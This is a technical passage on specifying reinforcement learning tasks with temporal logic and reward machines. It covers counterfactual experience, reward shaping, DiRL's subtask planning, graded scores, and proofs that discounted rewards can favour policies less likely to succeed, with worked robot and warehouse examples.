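3. It attaches a reward of 1 to every transition into an accepting state and 0 to every other transition.

For *eventually (coffee and eventually office) and always not decoration*, this gives the four states in the table, one for each remaining formula that progression would produce.

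The third step can reward the robot more than once for the same delivery. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its trace satisfies the formula, and still satisfies it after another step on a plain square. If the episode continues, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the trace violates the formula. Camacho and colleagues prevent this by adding a clause that allows the robot to be at the office after getting coffee only at the last moment of the trace. Ending the episode at the first accepting state also works for this errand. It doesn't work for *always not decoration* on its own, because a single safe step satisfies that formula and the robot would be rewarded immediately. With a pure prohibition, the episode has to run its full length before the robot is rewarded.

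The machine can also become very large. A formula of length n can need about 2ⁿ states after the first step, and making the automaton deterministic can raise that to about 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 5 could need 2³² states, more than four billion. Camacho and colleagues note that existing translation tools work well in practice, so this worst case is a poor guide to ordinary errands. Milder growth is still common, as it was with parallel sequences of letters. For example, fetching ten items in any order takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) states, one for each set of items already collected.

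A single machine state also may not show how the agent got there. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) record whether each part of the formula is "true", "false" or "open" at every time step, without building the automaton. If the agent may collect two keys in any order, the record shows which one it picked up first. They suggest using such records to encourage varied exploration but have not yet tested this in training.

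### Learning from a coffee the robot never had

Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on pairs of position and machine state learns only that the office is no help in state 0. But the designer's machine also determines what would have happened in state 1: a reward of 1 and a completed errand. Counterfactual experience makes use of this. After each real move from s to s′, the program goes through every non-terminal machine state ū and adds the experience

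(s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, σ), s′, δᵤ(ū, σ))

to the learning data. Q-learning then updates its estimate q for each of them by

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α[r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a)],

where r̄ and ū′ are the reward and next machine state in that experience, the maximum is over the next action a′, and α is the learning rate. If ū′ is terminal, there is no future term. With α = 0.5 and estimates that start at 0, one accidental visit to the office raises the value of "enter the office while carrying coffee" from 0 to 0.5. When the robot finally finds coffee, it already has some idea where to take it.

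The invented experiences are sound because the machine state does not affect how the robot moves. The probability of reaching s′ from s is the same whether the machine is in state 0 or 1, so Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, provided it tries every action in every state infinitely often. If a full cup slowed the robot, the environment state would have to include the cup, and an experience recorded with an empty cup would provide little information about moving with a full one.

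Toro Icarte and colleagues tested counterfactual experience on two tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and found that it helped much more in the first. In that task, the robot ran back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With counterfactual experience, it completed an average of nine laps per episode by the end of training. A standard learner that also received the machine state, but no counterfactual experience, was no better than random after 30 million steps. In the second task, the robot had to pass a series of points in one direction, with the only large reward at the last. Counterfactual experience helped a little but unreliably, because the robot learned nothing about rewards from running towards one point until it had reached the last one.

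### Hints that cancel out

Counterfactual experience leaves the reward unchanged. Potential-based shaping changes it, but in a way that preserves the optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can replace the reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

for any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. The added terms cancel over an episode. The γΦ from one step is exactly offset by the −Φ from the next, which carries one more factor of γ. If terminal states have a potential of 0, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, and no policy can change that.

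Camacho and colleagues calculate the potential from the machine alone, treating the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any proposition true at any time. With γ = 0.9, the best return is 1 from state 1 (deliver now) and 0.9 from state 0 (get coffee, then deliver). The potentials are the negatives of these values, −1 for state 1 and −0.9 for state 0.

Waiting in state 0 then earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 per step, and waiting in state 1 earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. The slightly higher reward in state 1 indicates that having coffee is better. Picking up the coffee adds 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0. Delivering it earns the original 1 plus a bonus of 1. Oddly, breaking a decoration in state 0 also earns a bonus of 0.9.

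| Run | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain, coffee, plain, office | 0.729 | 0.09, 0, 0.1, 2 | 1.629 |
| decoration at the first step | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| plain squares for ever | 0 | 0.09 at every step | 0.9 |

Each return rises by exactly 0.9, so breaking a decoration is still no better than wandering for ever. But if the experimenter stops a wandering robot after ten steps and treats that as the end of the episode, its shaped return is only about 0.59, and breaking a decoration looks better than running out of time. Setting the potential to 0 at the cut-off fixes this.

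### What the office experiments found

The 2018 experiment used four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, visit four marked places in order, and deliver both coffee and mail. All four required the robot to leave the decorations intact. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 30 independent trials with γ = 0.9 and up to 50,000 training steps. Their algorithm, QRM, keeps separate value estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every move. In a grid world like this one, these updates are equivalent to using counterfactual experience. QRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally. Q-learning with the machine state but without the shared updates did not find an optimal policy in the time available. Methods that learned each subtask separately settled on routes that were too long.

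The later paper repeated the comparison with 60 trials and a different measure. The 2018 score was the discounted reward as a fraction of the best possible, which falls sharply with small delays. If the best route takes 100 steps, a route of 104 steps scores 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The same route scores 0.96 on the new measure, average reward per step. Some of the rival methods' apparent failure in 2018 may therefore have been due to a few extra steps.

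Counterfactual experience still did much better than plain Q-learning on the four tasks together, and shaping improved both. The gap was smaller when the robot had to learn only the combined coffee-and-mail task. Because of the extra updates, training on all four tasks took 32.1 seconds on average with counterfactual experience, compared with 2.9 seconds without it. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose every step is slow, but less clearly so for a fast simulator. Shaping did not help in the paper's continuous environments, and Camacho and colleagues had also found no benefit in the one continuous environment they tried.

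### Machines that read the state directly

All these experiments relied on a hand-written labelling function that was always correct. Much of the recent work tries to avoid writing this function by hand. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines replace the propositions on transitions with conditions on the state itself, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3", so the environment only has to supply its usual state and reward. On the errand with two inner offices, their algorithm performed exactly like QRM. They expected this, because the conditions pick out the same squares as the labels did. Their method is more convenient, but it needs a state with meaningful coordinates, because nobody can write "there is coffee here" as a short inequality over camera pixels.

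A second algorithm in the same paper learns the machine as well. It starts with a single-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with the environment's. Whenever the two differ, it saves the run as a counterexample, and a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that fits all the saved runs. In the grid version, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the true one on every possible run. In the continuous version, when the algorithm also had to work out the conditions, it misplaced some boundaries of the first office by up to about 0.002 of a square, and the resulting policy was good but not optimal. The algorithm recovers a specification from rewards that already depend on the robot's history, so someone still has to program those rewards first.

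*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) keeps the temporal formula but allows arithmetic and data inside it. A warehouse robot's condition for picking up a box can require that the robot is within a distance r of the box, and that the box has ID H123 and weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver checks the condition, so a new task needs a new formula but no new detector code. The numbers in the formula also make hindsight experience replay possible. If the robot stops two metres short of the box, the learner can treat the run as a success for a box at that spot. A bare proposition like "at the box" contains no position to change. In continuous control tasks with complex goals, combining hindsight experience replay with counterfactual experience worked better than counterfactual experience alone.

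## A warehouse robot with long routes

Any robot on a long route has the same difficulty as HalfCheetah in its second task. Until the robot first finishes the route, every run earns 0, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

### How long the first reward takes

Suppose a route has k stages, and a robot moving at random completes each stage with probability 0.1 after completing the earlier ones. If it hits an obstacle or runs out of time, the episode ends and the robot returns to the start. The robot finishes the whole route with probability 0.1ᵏ per episode, so it needs 10ᵏ episodes on average to get its first reward.

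| Stages | Chance of finishing in one episode | Average episodes to the first reward | Same, if each stage is a separate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 40 |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 100 million | 80 |

In the last column, the robot practises one stage at a time, starting each where the previous one ended, and gets a reward for each. The waiting times then add up instead of multiplying. They would also add up if the robot could wander for ever without losing its progress, so the very long waits come from combining long tasks with restarts. The table covers only the wait for a first reward, and learning to repeat the success takes longer.

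The two main ways a designer can shorten the wait are to split the task into stages and to score failed runs by how close they came to success.

### Writing a route in SPECTRL

Jothimurugan and colleagues use a warehouse in which the robot's state is its position and its action is a velocity. The robot starts somewhere in region A and has to reach region B through either of two corners, C1 or C2, without touching the obstacles O. No direct path leads from C2 to B, so the robot should go through C1, but it has to discover this. Longer tasks continue from B to further regions, with a new choice of corners on each leg.

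They write these tasks in SPECTRL, a small language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019) introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. It has four constructions:

- **achieve b**: at least one state in the run satisfies b.
- **φ ensuring b**: the run satisfies φ, and every state in it satisfies b.
- **φ₁; φ₂**: the run splits into two parts, the first satisfying φ₁ and the second satisfying φ₂.
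- **φ₁ or φ₂**: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

Here b is a condition on the current state, such as "within distance 1 of this point", or several such conditions joined by "and" and "or". The warehouse task is *((achieve C1 or achieve C2); achieve B) ensuring avoid O*.

An infinite run satisfies a SPECTRL specification if some finite beginning of it does. The ban on obstacles therefore ends once the robot has reached B, and the task doesn't stay "undecided" as *always not blue* did. In exchange, the language is narrower. It cannot express patrolling forever, and "visit all of these in any order" has to be written as a choice between all the possible orders. With five places, there are already 120.

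### DiRL trains one policy for each leg

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents DiRL, a learning algorithm that first turns the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while staying safe. "Achieve" creates an edge, "ensuring" adds a safety condition to every edge, the semicolon joins one graph to the end of another, and "or" merges their starting points. The warehouse task gives four vertices (A, C1, C2 and B) and four edges. The number of vertices grows in proportion to the length of the specification, whereas an automaton for a general temporal formula can grow doubly exponentially.

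The graph does not show which legs are easy, so DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates the probability P that the policy completes it safely. It then finds the path with the highest product of these probabilities. Since Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, adds edge weights instead of multiplying probabilities, DiRL gives each edge the weight −log P. The path with the lowest total weight then has the highest product.

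Suppose training would produce these success rates:

| Leg | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A to C1 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| A to C2 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| C1 to B | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| C2 to B | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The algorithm alternates between training and planning:

1. It trains the two policies that leave A. C2 has the lower cost, so DiRL deals with it first.
2. It trains a policy from C2 to B. The whole route through C2 costs 0.051 + 2.303 = 2.354.
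3. C1, at 0.105, is now the cheapest region it has not dealt with. It trains a policy from C1 to B, and this route costs 0.157 in total.
4. B is now the cheapest remaining region. It is also the destination, so DiRL stops and returns the two policies on the route through C1.

The chosen route succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, compared with 0.095 for the route through C2. A learner that picked the corner it could reach more easily would have chosen C2. If there had been a third corner that the robot could reach only half the time, DiRL would have stopped before training any policy to leave it, because the negative log probability of reaching that corner (0.693) is already higher than that of completing the chosen route (0.157).

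The order of training also matters because a policy from C1 to B needs realistic starting positions, which depend on how the robot gets to C1. DiRL trains each policy from the positions the robot reaches by following the earlier policies on the route most likely to succeed.

### Results as the routes get longer

The main test used five specifications of increasing length in a 16-room building, each made of legs like the one in the warehouse. Jothimurugan and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, while the other methods all failed beyond the second. The number of steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, as in the last column of the first table. DiRL also learned all five specifications when the experimenters blocked many of the doors.

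The other methods included two algorithms for reward machines, one with counterfactual experience and one without. The experimenters wrote these machines by hand and gave them continuous rewards, so sparse reward alone does not explain why the algorithms failed. According to the paper, they failed because they learn which route to take by trial and error instead of planning it. Another method, R-AVI, does plan, but it trains the policy for each edge several times from different starting positions, while DiRL trains each one at most once.

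DiRL had help from shaped rewards within each leg. It also assumes that a simulator can restart the robot from any state it has already visited, which is impossible with a physical robot. The paper suggests using the learned policies to drive the robot to the start of each new leg instead. This takes extra steps, though not many if those policies are reliable.

The approach also taught a simulated robot arm to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that this took fewer than 400,000 samples. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) starts from the same kind of graph and tries to minimise the total number of steps spent exploring and learning the subtasks.

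### What DiRL gives up

With a binary reward and a fixed horizon, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to succeed. DiRL gives up this guarantee and guarantees only that the policy it returns satisfies the specification with at least the probability found by multiplying the success probabilities along its path. The true probability can be higher, because a robot that strays from the planned route may still complete the task another way.

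The result may not be optimal, partly because DiRL commits to a single route. Suppose the robot starts in the left or right half of A with equal probability. From the left, the route through one corner succeeds 90% of the time and the route through the other succeeds 50% of the time. From the right, these figures are reversed. Either route averages 70%, but a robot that chose its route based on where it started would succeed 90% of the time.

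DiRL also trains each policy to reach the next region without regard to what follows, so it would be myopic in the two rooms with locking doors. Good planning over the graph cannot fix this, because the graph represents both blue squares as one region. Dijkstra's algorithm also relies on fixed edge weights, but here the weight of an edge leaving a region depends on how the robot arrived there, so processing the region with the lowest total weight first is only a heuristic.

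### Scoring how close a run came

The alternative is to keep the task whole and replace the verdict with a number. Li and colleagues do this with truncated linear temporal logic, whose basic facts are inequalities such as "the distance to B is less than 1". These are its main rules for quantitative semantics:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(s) |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
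| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| eventually φ | the largest score of φ at any time in the run |
| always φ | the smallest score of φ at any time in the run |

For "φ until ψ", each moment gets the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score before it, and the formula's score is the largest of these values. The run satisfies the formula if the score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

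Take a robot that has to come within 1 metre of B and always stay more than 0.5 metres from the nearest obstacle.

| Step | Distance to B | Score for reaching B | Distance to obstacle | Score for staying clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 |

The "eventually" part scores 0.6, its highest value during the run, and the "always" part scores 0.3, its lowest. The whole formula scores the smaller of these, 0.3, so the robot did the task with 0.3 metres to spare. The run would have scored −1 if it had ended after step 3, and −5 if the robot had never left its starting point. A binary reward would be 0 for both failures, but the graded score shows that the first was much closer to success.

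Li and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance-based reward did about as well as the logical score. When it had to visit three goals in order, the logical score did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward with fixed values for goals and collisions. The comparison somewhat favours the logical score, because Li and colleagues also used it to measure performance.

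A test on a physical Baxter robot avoids that problem. The robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the table or the toaster, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and then opening it. After training on the logical score, it succeeded in all ten trials. With a hand-made reward that added up terms for the slot, the toaster and the gripper, it never learned when to open the gripper, and the result depended heavily on the terms' weights. The logical score instead takes the minimum across the parts of the task, so training concentrates on the worst-performing part.

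But the minimum depends on units. If one part of the formula ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, changes in one can swamp the other. Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's score by hand, which brought back some of the tuning they wanted to avoid. The score is also available only after the run ends, and although it distinguishes between failures, it doesn't show which action was responsible.

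The original SPECTRL tool combines scores with memory. For a task such as "reach q, then p, avoid the obstacle and don't run out of fuel", its monitor records how close the robot came to the centre of each target, its closest approach to the obstacle and its lowest fuel level. A run that completes the task receives the smallest of these four values as its reward, and unfinished runs get partial credit. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this partial credit preserves the optimal policy when actions have predictable effects. The tool succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task in their benchmark, but it scaled poorly in the 16 rooms, which shows that grading a long task is not enough to make it easy to learn.

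### Boolean and quantitative monitors

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a graded reward at every step instead of only at the end. Its propositions take values between 0 and 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the tilt reaches 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. "Not" subtracts a value from 1, and the other rules again use minimum and maximum. The monitor stores the best or worst value so far for each part of the formula and updates the reward after each action. If the robot breaks a safety rule, the monitor blocks all further positive reward.

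In 12 standard environments, they compared this quantitative monitor with a Boolean one, which recognises only true and false, and with each environment's hand-made reward. The table shows average task completion in eight of these environments.

| Environment | Hand-made reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
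| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.45% | 43.44% | 45.61% |
| Taxi | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96% | 27.10% | 28.70% |
| Sokoban | 50.23% | 52.00% | 53.15% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments. The gain was very large in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and under two percentage points in several others. In Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the Boolean monitor did better by about three points. The hand-made reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine environments, though some of these rewards used information the monitors did not have.

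These percentages measure "task completion", which is graded, so they are not success rates. For the pole on the cart, task completion is the average of the same two quantities that the quantitative monitor rewards. The percentages are also averaged over all of training, so they mix how fast an agent learns with how well it eventually performs. The results are good evidence that graded rewards speed up learning in some environments, but they do not show that the trained agents satisfy their specifications more often.

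The gains in grid worlds were small because Adalat and Belardinelli often kept true-or-false signals there. They did so because a graded score is only as useful as its measure of distance, and straight-line or grid distance ignores obstacles. The warehouse has the same problem. Under either measure, a robot at C2 would score better by pressing up against whatever blocks the direct way to B than by turning back towards C1.

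### A higher score with fewer successes

The graded score and the verdict always agree on a single run, but once scores are averaged over many runs, the two can rank policies differently. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the shelves on its way to B and can take either of two aisles.

| Policy | Successful runs | Failed runs | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
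| Narrow aisle | 95%, each scoring 0.1 | 5%, each scoring −0.1 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Wide aisle | 60%, each scoring 0.8 | 40%, each scoring −0.2 | 0.40 | 60% |

The wide aisle gives the robot plenty of room when all goes well, but a forklift often forces it too close to the shelves. Training on the graded score still favours the wide aisle, because large margins in the good runs make up for frequent small violations, whereas training on the binary reward favours the narrow aisle. The designer asked for a distance of at least 0.5 metres, so extra room shouldn't compensate for failures.

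For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do not maximise the average score in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. Signal temporal logic adds time limits to conditions on measured quantities, such as "return to the centre within 30 steps". Their reward machine uses timers and bases the reward on whether the run meets the specification. It can also treat each measurement as slightly uncertain, so a robot just inside a boundary earns less than one well inside it.

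They tested this in five simulated environments, including several robot arms. The robot had to visit a region on one side and then one on the other without leaving a safe zone. In the harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. On the easier version, their method quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate and beat agents trained on the graded score in every environment except Fetch, where those agents were competitive. On the harder version, the agents trained on the graded score did much worse, while the reward machine still achieved optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates.

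This does not show that the graded score was the cause, because the agents trained on it also had to work out the stage of the task from past observations, while the reward machine tracked the stage for the other agents. Bozkurt and colleagues made a more informative comparison within the method by also running the machine with sharp boundaries and no simulated uncertainty. Satisfaction rates were generally similar, but the version with soft boundaries usually left larger margins. So a designer can encourage a margin without letting it replace success as the main objective.

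### Treating a failed run as practice

Hindsight experience replay lets the robot learn from a failed run by relabeling it as a success for the place the robot did reach. The reward for the real target is still 1 or 0.

A task with stages complicates this, because reaching the right place at the wrong stage is not success. Olivieri and colleagues therefore define a goal as a pair of an environment state and an automaton stage. For each run, their program first makes copies as if the run had taken place at other stages, as in counterfactual experience. It then relabels the original and the copies with the point each one reached. The robot can therefore use a single run to learn about other stages, through the copies, and about other places, through the relabelling.

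They tested four versions of a parking task, with 20 training runs for each method:

- Drive through a checkpoint and then to a target position.
- Drive through two checkpoints in any order and then to the target.
- Drive through one checkpoint and then park in a particular spot, facing the right way.
- Drive through two checkpoints in any order and then park in that spot.

Counterfactual experience was about as good as the best method on the first two tasks. It fell behind on the third, where the exact parking position was hard to find at all. On the fourth, only the combination of counterfactual experience and relabelling learned a successful policy. On a two-jointed arm, the combination did not clearly lead in success rate, although it learned faster on two of the three tasks.

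Relabelling can mislead the learner when actions have uncertain effects. If a robot slides into a corner by luck, relabelling records a success for that corner, and the learner may overestimate how reliably the same actions lead there. Adalat and Belardinelli mention the risk of biased estimates, and add that substitute goals are hard to choose when there are very many states or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

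### Splitting the task without losing sight of the next stage

*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues) combines graded scores with a graph of subtasks. It defines the value of a state as the best score the robot can still achieve from there. The score for two tasks together is the minimum of their separate scores, but their values can't be combined this way. For example, a robot may be able to reach B by driving through an obstacle, and to avoid all obstacles by standing still. Each task has a good value on its own, but the robot may have no way of doing both.

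They solve this by including the rest of the task in the definition of the next target. For "reach blue and then green", the first target is a blue square from which the robot can still reach green. In the room with no green square, the remaining task has a negative value, so the blue square there does not count. This removes the fault DiRL would have in the locked rooms. When two targets can be visited in any order, the robot may go to either one first if it can still safely reach the other.

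Each subtask then needs only a simple rule. Leaving out discounting, the value of reaching a target safely is

V = min{max{r, V⁺}, q}

where r is the score for being at the target now, q is the score for being safe now, and V⁺ is the value of the best next state. If the robot is far from the target (r = −2), can reach it later with a margin of 0.5, and is currently 0.3 metres clear of danger, then V = min{max{−2, 0.5}, 0.3} = 0.3. The learning algorithm, VDPPO, trains all the subtasks at the same time. It uses one network for the values and another for the policies, and each subtask uses the current estimates for the ones that follow it.

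In a simple simulation of a moving point, VDPPO learned to visit up to 128 targets in a fixed order. It outperformed the other methods, including a standard algorithm trained directly on the graded score. Sharpless and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the chance of completing a nested task at random falls exponentially with its depth. VDPPO also had the highest success rate on three harder simulated tasks. On real hardware, a drone and a four-legged robot learned to herd three other drones through a narrow gap. In a second hardware task, two drones and the four-legged robot coordinated deliveries without crashing.

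The theory uses graded scores, but most of the conditions in these experiments were binary or nearly so. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the method splits up the task, as it did with DiRL. The paper also warns that graded scores can cause odd behaviour even when the robot satisfies the specification. For example, the robot may reach a target and then move far away to increase its safety margin.

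Visiting N targets in any order still requires 2ᴺ − 1 values, or 1,023 for ten targets. Random outcomes are a further problem, because the exact decomposition uses minimums and maximums, and the minimum of two averages can differ from the average of the minimums. Suppose the robot is equally likely to score 1 for reaching its target and −1 for safety, or the reverse. Each part averages 0, but the complete task takes the lower score, so it scores −1 every time. The calculated values are therefore not exact on a slippery floor, although Sharpless and colleagues note that training of this kind has still worked in practice.

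## A four-state example where the best-paid policy fails half the time

Shaping, subtasks and graded scores can all help an agent find a policy with a high return. But with a discount factor below 1, the policy with the highest return is sometimes not the one most likely to complete the task, even for a task as simple as "eventually reach the goal".

### A quick gamble and a slow certainty

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use a decision process with four states: a start, a goal, a waiting state and a dead end. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a version with simpler numbers. The agent has one real choice, which it makes at the start:

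- The quick route leads straight to the goal with probability 0.5 and to the dead end otherwise.
- The slow route leads to the waiting state. From there, the agent reaches the goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays put.

The agent can never leave the goal or the dead end, so the quick route succeeds half the time. The slow route succeeds with probability 1 for any ε above 0, because the chance of still waiting after n steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shrinks to 0 as n grows.

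Suppose the agent earns 1 for every action it takes in the goal state. If it arrives after k steps, its return is γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = γᵏ/(1 − γ). The quick route arrives after one step in half of all runs, so its expected return is

γ / [2(1 − γ)].

On the slow route, the agent arrives after exactly k steps with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻², where k is at least 2. Multiplying each probability by its return and summing the geometric series gives

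εγ² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the quick route earns 4.5 and the slow route earns 0.0405/0.0145, or about 2.79.

The problem remains even if the agent earns a single reward of 1 on arrival instead of repeated rewards for one success. Both returns shrink by the same factor, γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 here, so their order stays the same.

| Route | Chance of success | Return, 1 per step at the goal | Return, 1 on arrival |
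|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 1 | 2.79 | 0.31 |

The three-valued reward gives the same figures as the last column, because the dead end leaves the verdict undecided, like the locked room.

From the two formulas, the slow route earns more if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, or equivalently if its average length is below 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.9, these limits are about 0.111 and 10 steps, but the slow route takes 21 steps on average. Raising γ to 0.96 raises the step limit to 25, so the slow route then earns more. But if ε were 0.01, the slow route would take 101 steps on average, and γ would have to be just above 0.99.

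A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance of the episode ending after each step. The return of 0.31 is the probability that an agent on the slow route arrives before that happens. So the agent is in effect learning a different task, "reach the goal before a random deadline", and the gamble is the better choice for that task. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) makes such deadlines explicit in a variant of LTL whose operators expire at random.

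The loss in success probability can be much greater than one half. With γ = 0.9, a quick route that succeeds 1% of the time still earns more reward than a route that always succeeds but takes 1,000 steps on average.

### How large should the penalty be?

A designer who knows the map could attach a reward of −1 to the dead end. The quick route's return on arrival then falls from 0.5 to 0, so the slow route has the higher return. But this result also depends on the numbers. If the quick route succeeded 60% of the time and ε were 0.01, its return would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the slow route's would be about 0.08.

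Even without discounting, the binary and three-valued rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of episodes and violates the specification in the rest, while policy B succeeds in 55% and times out in the rest. With a penalty of c for a violation, A earns 0.6 − 0.4c and B earns 0.55. A therefore ranks higher under the binary reward (c = 0), B ranks higher under the three-valued reward (c = 1), and the ranking flips at c = 0.125. The formula does not determine c, which sets how much extra success a policy needs to make up for each extra percentage point of violation. It needs one point at c = 1 and an eighth of a point at c = 0.125.

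If the agent can incur the penalty repeatedly, the right penalty size also depends on the environment. Littman and colleagues give an example in which the agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The second route is better for any p below 1, because the first always violates the task.

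The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The second route has the higher expected return if r is above 0.16 for p = 0.1, above 0.48 for p = 0.15, and above 3.04 for p = 0.19. At p = 0.3, no value of r achieves this. The discounted penalty is 0.8r for passing through a bad state once and 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 4r for staying in one forever. The second route therefore has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4r = 1.2r, so increasing r puts it further behind the first.

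A reward based on verdicts handles this case correctly. The first bad state counts as a violation and ends the episode, so a long stay is penalized no more than a short one. Littman and colleagues get the same effect by making the reward depend on whether the agent has already entered a bad state.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

In the four-state example, a designer who knows ε can choose a suitable discount factor. A learning agent's designer usually doesn't know it. Alur and colleagues prove that no cleverer reward solves this problem in general. The order of the choices matters:

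1. Someone fixes the states, the actions, the starting state and the labels.
2. The designer, who can see all of this, chooses any reward machine and any discount factor below 1.
3. Someone else then chooses the transition probabilities.

For the task "eventually reach the goal" and the four-state layout, whatever is chosen in step 2, some choice in step 3 produces a policy that has the highest return but not the highest probability of success.

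The proof starts with a quick route that always succeeds and a waiting state that the agent can never leave. A correct reward must then give the quick route a higher return by some margin. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which rewards can change the return by less than half that margin. Now suppose the agent can leave the waiting state, but with a probability so small that it almost certainly stays there for the first t steps. The slow route's return hardly changes, although it now reaches the goal with probability 1. If the quick route is then given a tiny chance of failure, it becomes less likely to reach the goal than the slow route but still earns a higher return.

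The proof doesn't require a reward machine to have finitely many states, so the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety tasks such as *always not blue*.

The theorem applies only to discounted returns, and a suitable reward may still exist for one environment with known probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that reward machines can express every LTL task if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead. The theorem's proof shows only that the policy with the highest return is suboptimal at the task, perhaps by very little. The large losses above come from the simple reward on arrival.

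### When one chance in ten thousand reverses the answer

Even without a translation into rewards, an agent could try to estimate the transition probabilities and calculate the best policy from them. But for tasks with no time limit, small errors in the estimates can make this approach fail.

Littman and colleagues describe an agent that must stay in a good state forever. At each step it chooses between two actions, which keep it there with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.9999, always choosing the first action succeeds with probability 1, while always choosing the second succeeds with probability 0 because the agent eventually leaves the good state. Swapping the two values changes each by only 0.0001, but the policy of always choosing the first action then succeeds with probability 0.

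Discounted returns don't jump like this. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in the good state and γ = 0.9, the first action has a return of 10 and the second about 9.99, because slips that typically happen after thousands of steps have almost no effect on the return. This insensitivity to the distant future made discounting a poor way to evaluate the slow route, but it also makes discounted rewards much easier to learn from.

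### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a tolerance and an acceptable failure rate δ. After a certain number of samples, the algorithm must return a policy within that tolerance of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. This number may depend on the tolerance, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities, because then the user wouldn't know when to stop training.

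*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses two nearly identical environments to show why this is impossible for "eventually reach the goal". In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, action 2 leads to a trap with probability p, and the agent otherwise stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions.

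Until the agent has seen itself leave the starting state, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. Whatever it guesses, its chance of choosing a good policy is at most one half in at least one of them. The chance of seeing nothing useful in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the failure rate in that environment is at least half of this. Keeping it below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

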